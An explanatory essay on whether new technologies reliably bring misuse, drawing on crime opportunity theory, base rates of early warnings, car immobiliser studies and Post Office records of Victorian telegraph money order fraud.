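# Does new technology reliably bring misuse? The record, and how early warnings about social media, cryptocurrency and AI were received

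## What counts as misuse, and what "reliably" could mean

Technology misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to defraud or harm other people. Examples go back at least to the telegraph, and many of the best-remembered ones come with a story about someone who predicted them. People often conclude from these stories that new technology reliably brings misuse and that critics reliably see it coming. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what counts as misuse and what "reliably" means.

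Much of the current argument draws on social media, cryptocurrency and AI. Social media are online services where users publish to one another, usually with software ranking what each person sees. Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006.

Cryptocurrency is digital money tracked on a ledger that a network of computers keeps, with no bank in charge. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency to last, began running in January 2009, a few months after someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design. Ethereum, launched in 2015, made it easy for anyone to issue a new token.

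Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video on request. It reached a mass audience when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By early 2026 almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts.

### Misuse, accident and harm from ordinary use

In the most familiar kind of misuse, outsiders take a technology built for another purpose and use it to harm its users or third parties, as when criminals have an AI system write scam messages. Insiders can do the same, as when an employee sells customers' records.

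Fraud by a technology's own promoters differs from misuse by outsiders because the promoters use the technology itself to attract victims. In January 2022 a California jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors by misleading them about what the company's machines could do. The fraud didn't require anyone to break into the machines or divert them from their purpose, so better security, the usual answer to outsiders, would not have prevented it.

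Harm from ordinary use is damage that occurs when people use a technology as its makers intended. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent account this helped to start and widen the war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but they were used as intended.

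In an accident, a system behaves in a way that nobody intended. In early 2018, a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Nobody meant to hurt anyone, so the crash was not misuse, but calling it an accident leaves out most of the explanation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both labels direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes and away from the incentives that led there.

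The labels matter when we judge whether a critic was right. A person who warned in 2005 that swindlers would find victims on social networks was warning of misuse. If ordinary scrolling later turned out to keep teenagers awake, that would be a real harm, but it would not make the 2005 warning correct.

Legal usage is different again. The European Commission's *Article 3* page shows that the European Union's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of a system outside its intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition doesn't require intent to harm, so it could cover an office worker who uses a letter-drafting tool to work out a medicine dose. The intended purpose is the one the provider states, so a provider who sells a worthless system for that purpose commits fraud but not "misuse" in this sense.

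### Three readings of "reliably"

The weakest reading is that **some misuse always appears**. One well-documented case for each technology supports it. Someone could refute it by finding a widely used technology with no misuse, after a search thorough enough that it would probably have found any. A fair test would also require choosing the technologies before looking for crimes, because a list compiled from crime reports can only confirm the claim. The reading is probably true of anything with a large public, because even if only one user in a million is dishonest, a system with a billion users has a thousand dishonest ones. But it gives little guidance, since it applies about equally to payment networks and bicycles.

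**Total harm rises.** Testing this reading requires a comparison with what would have happened without the technology. If a thief gives up burglary for email fraud, statistics on email fraud will go up, but the total number of victims may not. The reading would be supported if losses across all methods of crime rose after a technology spread, and rose more where people adopted it than where they did not. Evidence against it would be an older offence that falls by as much as the new one grows, or a technology that prevents more crime than it makes possible.

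Percentages can mislead in both directions. If activity on a network grows tenfold while the illicit share (the part of all activity that is criminal) falls by half, crime still grows fivefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scams, fraud and blackmail involving AI as well documented, but systematic data on their prevalence and severity as limited. Such documentation is enough to show that some misuse has appeared, but not that total harm has risen.

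**The particular misuse can be named in advance.** This is the most demanding reading and the most useful one, because a company or a regulator can prepare for a named scam far more easily than for "bad actors" in general. Testing it requires dated statements that specify both the harm and the mechanism and can be checked against events. Such statements exist for other hazards. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first reports of injuries from radiation to 1896, the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and a similar signal about CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974. All three concern ordinary use rather than misuse, so they show that early warning is possible but not that anyone can foresee what criminals will do. Specific predictions that fail and serious misuse that nobody predicted both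 count against this reading.

An early warning can be a prediction, but it can also be a public or private statement that a technology is already causing harm, made before most people accept that it is. A warning is borne out if the harm later occurs by the mechanism named and on a scale that matters. Scorers should settle that mechanism and scale before looking at the outcome, because people who know an outcome tend to overrate how foreseeable it was (hindsight bias).

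Misuse can be foreseen without being intended. A company may expect some fraud on its product and want none of it, but launch anyway because it judges that the benefits are larger.

These claims are independent of each other. Misuse could follow every new technology in forms that nobody predicted. A critic could also accurately predict a new swindle that only replaces an old one.

### Counting the warnings that failed

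If a historian starts from known harms and finds fifty critics who warned of them, the list can't show how often critics are right, even if every entry is accurate. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, acknowledge this problem in the European Environment Agency's own first volume, where every case study involved warnings that led to no preventive action. The editors had invited industry representatives to send examples of precaution that proved unnecessary, but no suitable ones emerged.

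We lack a base rate, the share of all cases of a kind, remembered or forgotten, in which something happened. To find it, we need to sort cases by whether anyone warned of the harm and whether the harm occurred. The figures in this table are invented. They assume that each warning names a different harm and that nobody acted on any of the warnings.

| Invented example | Harm occurred | No harm occurred | Total |
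|---|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | 40 (borne out) | 160 (false alarms) | 200 |
| Nobody warned | 15 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 55 | unknown | unknown |

Critics foretold 40 of the 55 harms, or 73%, but only 40 of the 200 warnings, or 20%, came true. A journalist who investigates disasters and searches the archives will find a neglected critic behind nearly three in four, and may conclude that critics always saw the harm coming. An official who has read all 200 warnings will remember that four in five came to nothing, and may conclude that alarms are usually wrong. The journalist's "always" is an exaggeration, but both rates are correct, since the first is a share of harms and the second is a share of warnings.

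The official's figure is the relevant one for deciding how to respond to a new warning, because the official has the warning but does not yet know the outcome. Even at 20%, a precaution that would fully prevent the harm pays for itself on average if the harm would cost more than five times as much as the precaution.

The unknown cell counts the possible harms that nobody warned of and that never happened. Its size doesn't change the 73% or the 20%, but it determines how much information the critics' warnings carried. If there were 60 of these, then 15 of 75 unwarned possibilities turned into real harms. That is 20%, the same rate as for the warned ones, so the warnings carried no information. If there were 1,485, then 15 of 1,500 turned into real harms, or 1%, and the harms that critics warned of were twenty times as likely to happen as the others.

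Weather forecasters have worked with this problem since the nineteenth century. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing routine tornado forecasts for eighteen regions of the country. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* counts 2,803 forecasts, of which 100 predicted a tornado. Finley claimed an accuracy of 95.6% to 98.6%. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives the full results. Tornadoes followed 28 of the 100 tornado forecasts. Another 23 struck where Finley had forecast none, and the other 2,680 forecasts of no tornado were correct. A critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% accurate.

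That critic was right about the score, but the score was a poor measure. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and less than 1% of the forecasts of no tornado, so the forecasts were informative even though 72 of the 100 alarms were false. Someone who dismisses every alarm about technology has the same advantage on this score as the "no tornado" forecaster. In the invented example, with 1,485 in the unknown cell, dismissing every alarm would be right in 97% of cases, compared with 90% for the critics, but would miss all 55 harms.

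Modern tornado warnings also show that reducing false alarms can mean missing more real events. The US weather service aims for no more than 71% of its warnings to be false alarms and for a detection rate of at least 72%, measured as the average share of a tornado's track that a warning covers. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) found that the service had met its false alarm goal in nine of the last twelve years but had consistently missed its detection goal over the same period. The evaluation could not establish the cause, but it cites research suggesting that forecasters set a higher bar for issuing a warning after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011. Forecasters then issued fewer warnings, and more tornadoes arrived without one. An institution that grows tired of false alarms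 about technology could likewise start missing more real problems without noticing, since nobody measures its detection rate.

Finley's forecasts were easy to count because he made two a day for each of eighteen regions. Warnings about technology have no such fixed units. "Criminals will use this" might count as one warning or as thirty, and one researcher may treat a harm as a single event while another divides it by country or type of victim. Anyone who reports a success rate for critics has made these choices, which can change the rate a lot.

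### Undecided cases and heeded warnings

Some cases have no verdict yet, and how a count classifies them can determine its result. Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alarms about health and the environment that other writers had dismissed as needless. They judged about a third to be real risks and classed roughly another third as "the jury is still out". Only four met their definition of a regulatory false positive, which requires that regulators acted and that later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. The scare about the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, because the harm did not occur even though the authorities did nothing to prevent it. It does not meet Hansen and Tickner's definition, because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected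 that an earlier version of the count labelled many highly uncertain risks as real.

A warning that people heed is harder still to classify. If their response works, no harm occurs, and the case looks like a false alarm. The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is the standard example. Many programs stored the year as two digits and so might have read 2000 as 1900. Slate reported estimates of about $300 billion to $500 billion for worldwide spending on preparations, and the new year then passed with little disruption. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations to coordinate the work, announced that the effort had averted significant disruption of everyday life in many parts of the world. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, was subtitled "Crisis Averted". Both bodies existed only because of the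 problem, so neither was a disinterested judge, and Slate noted that the committee avoided looking deeply into whether the money had been well spent.

A quiet New Year's Day is consistent with both a successful repair and a needless one. To tell which it was, an investigator would have to find out what happened to comparable organisations that left their programs alone.

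## Theory: why criminologists expect misuse to follow a new technology

Crime opportunity theory is about what makes an offence possible and worthwhile in a given situation, whereas most theories of crime are about why some people become offenders. It applies more directly to technology than those theories do, because a new product can change the situation without changing anyone's character. The theory grew out of *Crime as Opportunity*, a short study of car theft and bus vandalism that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published in 1976.

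### Offender, target and guardian

In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) set out the basic theory that a theft or an attack requires a likely offender and a suitable target to meet at a time and place without a capable guardian. The target can be a person or an object. A guardian is anyone whose presence would deter the offender, and is more often a neighbour or a doorman than a police officer.

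Crime can therefore rise without any increase in the number of dishonest people. Burglary rose in the United States and western Europe during the 1960s and 1970s, when household electronics were becoming light enough to carry and more women were taking full-time jobs, which left more homes empty during the day. Felson and Clarke report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale. Many other things changed in those decades, so the correlation is weak evidence of a cause. But it illustrates the kind of cause the theory proposes, in which a change made for customers, such as a lighter television, also makes theft easier.

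The offender then weighs the effort and risk of the crime against the reward. This weighing is often hurried and short-sighted, and pays more attention to being interrupted on the spot than to a prison sentence years later. Farrell and Tilley (2026), in *Crime opportunity theory*, reduce it to a definition: a crime opportunity is any situation in which the benefits of committing a crime outweigh the costs. For a single attempt, the condition looks like this:

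p × G > c + q × L

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and G is the gain if it does. c is what the offender puts into the attempt, including time. q is the chance of getting caught, and L is what the offender would then lose.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a swindle earns $1,000 from one recipient in every 50,000. If stamps cost 50 cents, sending 50,000 letters costs $25,000 to bring in $1,000. If an email costs a hundredth of a cent, sending 50,000 costs $5 and the swindler keeps $995. The risk of punishment could still make the scheme unprofitable. A 1% chance of losing $50,000 cuts the average profit by $500, so the swindle is still profitable, but a 2% chance cuts it by $1,000, leaving an average loss of $5.

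Only c differs between the two cases; the recipients are just as gullible and the swindler just as greedy. Fraud was also possible by post and telegraph, but at 50 cents a letter this swindler would need one victim in 2,000 to break even, and so would have to choose recipients carefully or take more from each victim. One remedy is a filter that deletes 999 of every 1,000 messages, which reduces the value of each message sent to 0.002 cents, less than it costs to send.

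### The crime harvest

Manufacturers rarely think about crime before they launch a product. In *Future Imperfect* (2001), Ekblom calls the usual result a "crime harvest", a term from his fellow criminologist Ken Pease. Some time after the launch, offenders find out what they can do with the product, and a wave of offences follows. The company then tries to add security to a product already in use, or customers have to put up with inconvenient precautions. Ekblom's example is the mobile phone.

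The theory suggests that theft lags because at first there are few units of a new product to steal and few people who want to buy a stolen one. Felson and Clarke divide a product's life into innovation, growth, mass marketing and saturation, and put most theft in the growth and mass-marketing stages, when many people want the product but can't yet afford it. They expected laptop thefts to decline to the level of calculator thefts as prices fell. This reasoning applies to products that people steal but not to those that offenders use as tools, since an email swindle works better when everyone has email.

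Examples picked from known crimes can illustrate the sequence, but they can't show how common it is. In their introduction to *Designing Out Crime from Products and Systems*, Clarke and Newman (2005) mention laptops and cash machines as products that set off small crime waves. They also say that only a small proportion of manufactured products promote crime.

Retrofitting can work very well. In the 1990s, American fraudsters "cloned" mobile phones to charge their calls to other people's accounts. This cost the phone companies more than $800 million in 1995. According to Clarke and Newman, the companies virtually eliminated cloning by extensively changing their software, and other kinds of phone fraud rose only modestly afterwards. The companies had a strong reason to act because they were losing their own money. Manufacturers have been much slower when the losses fell on customers, and some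 profit from a theft by selling the victim a replacement.

### How methods change

Police use the term modus operandi for how someone commits an offence, as distinct from the offence's legal category. In *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution*, Hammocks, Bowers and colleagues (2026) propose four mechanisms by which new methods arise: space, utility, pressure and attraction. They adapt these from biologists' account of how new species form.

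| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Space-driven | Places differ over long periods, so different methods work in them | Burglars in Florida reach some houses by boat, while burglars in British suburbs have climbed on wheeled rubbish bins |
| Utility-motivated | The setting stays the same, but offenders find a method that is easier, safer or more profitable | Fraudsters who sent the same fake email to everyone start writing to chosen victims |
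| Pressure-driven | A security measure, a law or a sudden shock blocks the old method | Card fraud shifts to online purchases after shops start asking for a PIN |
| Attraction-led | Offenders choose to move into a neighbouring setting | Bogus charity collectors start asking for money online |

One change can lead to another, as when Britain restricted cannabis in 1928 and sellers later offered synthetic substitutes that were legal but more harmful. Parliament banned the substitutes in 2016, although researchers had already warned that a ban might push users towards something worse.

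Hammocks and colleagues also argue that completely new types of crime are very rare, and that it is the method that changes. This depends partly on how one counts. The word "ram-raiding", for driving a car through a shop front to loot the shop, dates from 1991. Walsh, in *The Obsolescence of Crime Forms* (1994), explains that ram-raiding became possible when shops installed windows that reached the floor, and calls it a new crime, although by legal category it was a new way of committing burglary.

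A legal definition also makes new crimes rare almost automatically, because lawmakers can't ban an act until they know about it. The first people to do something new and harmful may therefore commit no crime. Hammocks and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent as an example of offending that the law didn't yet adequately cover. McQuade, in *Technology-enabled Crime, Policing and Security*, counts harmful acts as new even if they are legal when they first appear, and still concludes that truly new ones are rare. Neither work includes a count to support its claim of rarity.

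If criminologists are right to expect misuse to follow a new technology, "someone will use this for fraud" is a safe prediction about almost any new way to communicate or pay, and a critic deserves little credit for making it.

### Car theft, from immobilisers to relay theft

Car theft is the best-studied example of criminals changing their methods in response to security. An electronic immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting without the right code from the key. Hammocks and colleagues class the effect of immobilisers as pressure-driven because thieves could no longer start a car without its key, so some began stealing keys from people's homes. Manufacturers later introduced keyless entry, and thieves responded with relay theft, which exploits the key's wireless signal without the thief touching the key. Hammocks and colleagues class this step as utility-motivated because thieves found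 an easier and safer method in the same setting.

Relay theft also looks like a second crime harvest, because manufacturers released keyless entry as a convenience before they had secured it. The immobiliser was still blocking the older method, so one could also call the move to relay theft pressure-driven. The four mechanisms help organise a history, but because an analyst can choose among them afterwards, they are little help in predicting what thieves will do next. Hammocks and colleagues illustrate the mechanisms with examples but don't test them on data. They say measuring how common each one is would require software that can extract offenders' methods from the free text of police records.

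The number of thefts suggests that car thieves do not always catch up with new security measures, although the history of their methods gives that impression. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) compares General Motors models that received immobilisers from 1986 onwards with similar American models that did not, using figures for new cars stolen in their model year.

| Thefts per 1,000 cars produced | Annual average, 1983–88 | Annual average, 1992–95 | Change |
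|---|---|---|---|
| Models given immobilisers | 9.5 | 2.1 | −78% |
| Comparison models | 4.5 | 4.3 | −4% |

Thefts fell by 77% relative to the comparison models. General Motors started with the models that thieves liked best, so thefts of them might have fallen anyway. But that seems unlikely to explain why their theft rate went from about twice that of similar cars to about half of it within a few years.

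Thieves who can't take a protected car may take an unprotected one instead, which criminologists call displacement. Van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The engine immobiliser*, accounted for displacement when they studied the European Union's rule that all new cars must have an immobiliser. They estimate that the rule reduced car theft by 40% overall. Preventing one theft required fitting 34 cars at 50 euros each, a total cost of 1,700 euros.

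*Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a Home Office study of seven countries, estimates when half of each country's vehicles had immobilisers and compares recorded vehicle thefts before and after that date. In the five years before, the change in thefts ranged from a 33% fall in England and Wales to a 9% rise in Sweden and Australia. In the five years after, thefts fell by between 34% and 46% in every country. Some of the remaining thieves switched to robbery or to burglary for car keys. This displacement made some of the remaining offences more harmful but did not cancel the gain.

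Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline in car theft was due to immobilisers. Car theft in the United States fell by 80% between 1990 and 2020, and Farrell credits immobilisers with all of that fall and with the long declines in other rich countries. Morgan and colleagues tentatively credit them with between a quarter and a half of the fall in England and Wales. Recorded vehicle crime there began falling in 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had immobilisers, and thefts of cars without any security fell too. Farrell replies that manufacturers had already been fitting immobilisers to the models most at risk. That could explain why the fall began so early, but it less easily explains why thefts of unprotected cars also fell. The comparison of General Motors models is strong evidence that immobilisers protected the cars that had them, but it does not measure how much they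 contributed to a national decline.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In the seven countries Morgan and colleagues studied, half of all vehicles had an immobiliser eight to fourteen years after the first ones appeared. Laws requiring them applied only to new cars, so older cars remained easy to steal until they were scrapped. Security would have spread faster if manufacturers had built it in when few cars were on the road, but car theft was hardly a problem then.

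David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that remain easy to correct after a mistake, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem. The phone companies that stopped cloning had this advantage because they could change the software that ran their networks. Changing a country's cars takes longer because owners replace them one at a time.

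Lack of knowledge is not always the main obstacle, though. Farrell reports that drivers used at least 11 kinds of "anti joy ride" device in the first decade of the twentieth century. In 1967 a US presidential commission recommended a fundamental change to car ignition systems. The government soon required better ignition locks. An evaluation credited them with cutting car theft by about a third during the 1970s, but thieves learned to defeat them. In 1984 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to put identifying marks on the parts of frequently stolen models unless they fitted an effective anti-theft device. General Motors did not introduce its immobiliser until 1986. Some of the delay was technical, because a key containing a computer-readable code was not practical in 1967. More broadly, Farrell argues that businesses have little interest in preventing theft because victims and the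 public pay for it.

Crime opportunity theory also offers some help early on, when the least is known about a technology. A designer who can't foresee all of a product's social effects can still estimate what a thief would gain from it and how much effort and risk the theft would involve. Ekblom calls this learning to "think thief", and British officials tried something similar in forecasts that looked 20 years ahead.

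### What would count against the theory

Supporters of crime opportunity theory can say that security worked when thefts fall and that offenders adapted when thefts rise. A theory that can explain every outcome after the event is not much use. American car theft rose in some years of its long decline, and Farrell treats those years as consistent with an "arms race" between thieves and manufacturers. That may be true, but a steady fall would also have been consistent with an arms race.

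Farrell and Tilley's definition can cause the same problem. If we conclude that a crime's benefits outweighed its costs only because someone committed it, the theory is true by definition. Allowing for the offender's *perceived* costs makes the theory even harder to refute, because an analyst can always suppose that the offender misjudged them.

Researchers can test the theory by measuring the money and effort a crime takes separately, before looking at the crimes. The price of a stamp is on record, and a tester can time how long it takes to force a door. The theory then predicts that swindlers will not go on for years posting letters that cost 50 cents each and earn 2 cents. It also predicts that if doors and windows become much harder to force, burglaries by force will fall more than burglaries through unlocked doors.

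The burglary figures for England and Wales pass this test. Farrell and Tilley report that when burglary dropped sharply in the 1990s, the drop came from forced entries. Entries through unlocked doors, with keys or by deception did not fall until later. This is good evidence for the theory because most other proposed causes, such as a change in the number of young men, would have affected both kinds of entry.

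A related finding is weaker evidence. Farrell (2016), in *Attempted Crime and the Crime Drop*, reports that completed burglaries fell by 21% between 1993 and 1997, while attempts fell by only 2.1%. Farrell thinks burglars kept trying, failed because of better security and eventually gave up. That is plausible, but Farrell proposed it after seeing the figures. If attempts had fallen immediately, the theory could have explained that too, because better locks might have put burglars off at once.

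"Offenders adapt" could mean only that some offender somewhere will find another method, which no realistic evidence could refute. The evidence on immobilisers and phone cloning already refutes the stronger claim that offenders will make up everything they have lost. Felson and Clarke wrote in 1998 that no study had found complete displacement. They also cite suicide, where even people with very strong motives did not all turn to another method when one was removed. Suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,298 in 1958 to 3,693 in 1975, as a non-toxic gas supply replaced the poisonous one in British homes.

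The claim would be more useful if it specified the new method, how many offences that method will account for, and by when. For example, police records could disprove the prediction that, within five years, thefts with stolen keys will replace half of the thefts that immobilisers prevent.

### When misuse is rare, or dies out

The theory predicts little misuse when there is little to gain, when misuse takes a lot of effort or when guardians are usually present. Thieves seldom break into public telephones that accept only prepaid cards, because there is no cash inside. Most manufactured products probably offer offenders nothing they can't get more easily elsewhere, which would explain why so few products contribute to crime.

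A crime can also die out. Walsh lists 24 offences that had disappeared or nearly disappeared in Britain. In the case of highway robbery, every part of the opportunity changed. Road builders cleared the thickets where robbers hid, and busier roads and an organised police force provided more guardians. Travellers began leaving their valuables in banks, so a robbery brought in less. Horse theft all but vanished when cars replaced horses, and safebreaking declined as shops put floodlit safes on open view and explosives became harder to steal.

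Walsh concludes that these crimes mostly ended as an unintended result of economic and social change, and rarely because someone set out to end them. This doesn't contradict the evidence on immobilisers, since reducing a crime is easier than abolishing it. The list also isn't a fair sample of crimes, since it includes offences that Parliament abolished, such as being a "common scold". Walsh also admits that it is hard to say exactly when or why a type of crime stopped.

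One entry also shows that a crime can come back. Walsh thought that blackmail was fading because society had become more tolerant of adultery and homosexuality, leaving blackmailers fewer secrets to exploit. Thirty-two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed blackmail among the well-documented criminal uses of AI. Tolerance had reduced what blackmailers could gain from some secrets, but new technology had made threats easier to produce.

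Crime opportunity theory allows for technology to reduce crime overall as well as increase it. Farrell and Tilley credit better security with most of the long fall in crime in rich countries, which reached 80% or 90% for many offences in England and Wales. They are advocates of the theory, and when they compare their explanation with seven others on four tests they chose themselves, only theirs passes all four. But even if they are partly right, the theory supports only the claim that a technology will attract misuse where it makes some offence worth committing, not that new technology must increase the total harm from crime.

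### Opportunities that nobody uses

An opportunity can exist for years before anyone uses it, or may never be used. Hammocks and colleagues point out that offenders also need the right tools, skills and goals, and have to know the opportunity is there.

By 2016, for example, equipment that could defeat car immobilisers was available, but Morgan and colleagues found that few thieves seemed to be using it. They suggested four possible reasons. There may have been fewer would-be thieves than in the 1990s. The price of the equipment, and the need to buy it in advance, may have deterred people who steal on impulse. Cameras and number-plate recognition may have kept the risk of being caught high. Finally, word of the equipment may not have spread yet. This possibility worried them most, because it meant that thefts would rise once word spread.

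They could not tell which explanation was right. Ten years later, Farrell and Tilley reported that thefts of cars that are never recovered had recently risen in England and Wales, and thought new electronic weaknesses were the likely cause. The rise would be expected if knowledge had finally spread from experienced thieves to others. But if the weaknesses were new, thieves may have started exploiting them almost as soon as they appeared.

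## Archive evidence: fraud on the telegraph and through the post

The telegraph money order let people in Victorian Britain send cash by wire. Nobody is known to have abused it in its first two years, although many postal workers could have. Post Office files record what officials feared before the launch, which frauds they later found and how they responded. Dickinson (2024), in *Communications Technology, Crime, and Regulation*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, used these files to follow the service from the first proposal in 1888 to the 1950s.

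### How an order travelled

A customer sending money by telegraph paid it in at one post office, the office of issue, and the recipient collected it at another, the office of payment. The office of issue wrote the order on an "A" form, which a telegraphist sent by wire. Most orders probably passed through at least one transmitting office, where one telegraphist copied the incoming message onto a "B" form and another sent it on. At the office of payment, a telegraphist wrote the message on a "C" form and passed it to the counter, where a clerk paid the recipient. The office of issue also posted a paper confirmation, but this usually arrived the day after the money had been paid out. Anyone who could slip a convincing B or C form in among the genuine ones could therefore collect money that nobody had paid in.

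In 1881 the Post Office started selling postal orders on which the buyer could leave the recipient's name blank. The economist William Stanley Jevons had complained the year before that such orders lacked the security of bank cheques. Postal workers stole them from the mail, and other thieves altered them, for example by turning 4 shillings into 14.

When the Post Office proposed a trial of telegraph orders in July 1888, the Treasury refused to approve it unless the conditions ruled out fraud completely. The Treasury dropped this demand in March 1889, partly because similar services in the colonies seemed to have had little trouble. It insisted only that the Post Office charge customers enough to cover possible losses.

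The service opened on 2 September 1889. By 1891 officials were citing the lack of reported fraud as a reason to extend it to every sub-office.

### Each rule answered the last fraud

The first recorded fraud took place on 9 November 1891. Samuel Bryant, a telegraphist, had handled a genuine order from Canterbury while working in Dover six days earlier. Back at the Central Telegraph Office in London, he forged a B form with the genuine order's office of issue and serial number, but with a false name and a new destination, Borough High Street. He hid the form among press messages, and a colleague sent it on without suspecting anything. Bryant then destroyed the form, walked to Borough High Street and collected the money.

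The paper confirmation never arrived, which should have raised the alarm the next day. But the paying office didn't report it missing, and a clerk at the Money Order Office failed to tell a supervisor, so the investigators heard nothing for eight days. The Post Office responded by requiring a supervisor to sign every B form at a transmitting office. Someone also suggested that the paying office telegraph the office of issue to ask whether the order was real, but officials decided that one fraud did not justify the trouble.

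Dickinson describes several later frauds that got around the rules in force at the time.

| Date | How the forgers got around the rules | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 1892 | A Swansea telegraphist forged a C form at the office of payment, where no supervisor had to sign | Supervisors had to sign at paying offices too |
| October 1894 | A group of current and former postal workers forged the supervisors' signatures on three orders for £25 each | A committee recommended confirming large orders with the office of issue |
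| July–August 1895 | Another group collected money at several offices before the recommendation took effect | Paying offices had to confirm orders of £10 or more before paying |
| July 1898 | A London telegraphist sent orders for £7 and £8 straight down the wire, without a form | No new check, because the culprit was easy to identify |

After the Swansea fraud, Mr Phillips, the head of the Post Office's Confidential Enquiry Branch, asked again for confirmation by telegraph. He accepted that there had been only two frauds but warned that it took "time for the possibilities of fraud to suggest themselves to the dishonest". The controller of the Money Order Office replied that two small losses did not justify such a burdensome check. In 1893 a committee recommended lowering charges for customers, because the existing charges had more than covered the losses.

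Phillips's warning proved right within about two years, when the frauds became larger and better organised. Confirmation by telegraph could have stopped the 1894 fraud even if nobody had foreseen the forged signatures, because the office of issue would have had no record of the orders. The check was introduced more than three and a half years after it was first suggested. In December 1898 it stopped a forged order for £20, but only because the forger, who was in charge of the office that had to answer the query, happened not to be alone when it arrived.

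These few cases don't amount to a crime harvest, but they fit Phillips's idea that offenders need time to learn. That time varied a great deal. Orders between Britain and other countries began in 1898, and the first recorded fraud on that service came in April 1910.

### Dropping the checks

Confirmation, the check that worked best, also slowed the service down. Speed was the only advantage telegraph orders had over cheaper postal orders, and by January 1897 the Telegraph Branch was asking whether confirmation was driving customers away. In 1899 Phillips predicted that if the Post Office weakened or dropped the rule, fraud would return on a scale that "might even be gigantic".

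The investigators' own figures made this harder to argue. In May 1903 they reported that postal workers' forgeries of telegraph orders had cost taxpayers £163 in total between 1889 and 1902, and nothing since 1899. Phillips could take the low losses as proof that the checks worked, while the other branches saw them as a sign that the checks were excessive. As with the Y2K repairs, the losses were consistent with either view.

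The Post Office had already started to relax its signature rules in 1900, and in 1902 it raised the limit for a single order to £40. In 1905 it stopped requiring confirmation but kept the option of restoring it if the risk increased. It relied more on staff to notice anything suspicious, fining those it considered negligent and rewarding those who helped catch offenders.

From 1907 the files show more frauds. In May that year the Post Office found that a sub-postmaster had helped to obtain £367 by fraud in four days, more than twice the total loss for 1889 to 1902, although he paid it back. The increase only partly vindicates Phillips, because nothing in the files suggests that the fraud was gigantic, and a report in 1925 still described the losses to taxpayers as relatively small. The missing check also doesn't explain the whole increase, since Dickinson notes that the old rules would not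 have prevented many of the new frauds. A counter clerk in Mansfield, for example, invented orders that had never passed over the wire and covered them up with false entries in the accounts.

In the 1925 report, the investigators, by then called the Investigation Branch, gave a more specific warning. The Post Office now passed some orders between offices by telephone, so anyone who knew the standard wording could ring up and pretend to be a postal clerk. Only current and former employees had done this so far, but three of the five most recent series of forgeries had used the telephone. The investigators expected serious losses once other criminals learned of the method, and asked for some form of confirmation. The Post Office declined to act immediately.

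In 1957 a former Post Office employee obtained £1,300 by telephoning false orders to paying offices. The investigators had named the right method, but the offender had learned it while working there, so the case doesn't confirm that it had spread to criminals in general.

Dickinson argues that it is too simple to say that crime outruns regulation, because the Post Office sometimes knew about a gap and preferred to leave it open. Judging by the figures for 1889 to 1902, accepting some fraud was not obviously a bad decision, but those figures left out the cost of investigations and prosecutions, which Phillips thought was huge.

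### Wiretappers

The British forgers were mostly insiders. In the United States, outsiders could also tap the telegraph, because thousands of miles of wire were unguarded. A wiretapper only had to cut into a line and attach a copper wire with a receiver at the other end.

According to a book review republished by Bunk, Samuel Morse's attorney and publicist designed a code to keep messages secret a year after Morse sent the first long-distance telegram in 1844. The criminal cases came much later. Bunk's *The Wiretappers Who Invented a High-Tech Crime*, an extract from Brian Hochman's history *The Listeners*, traces wiretapping to soldiers who intercepted enemy messages in the Civil War. After the war, amateurs and corrupt telegraph operators carried out a rash of criminal wiretapping in New York and Washington.

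By then the telegraph also carried more information worth stealing. The stock ticker, invented in 1867, sent prices by wire as they changed, and traders came to depend on it. That year George Crowdrey, who had been a signal clerk in the war, plotted to divert companies' telegrams and pass the information to a group of Chicago businessmen. Spybusters' 2015 blog post *A Short History of Wiretapping* adds that news services stole one another's articles. Other swindlers intercepted horse race results, according to Reason.

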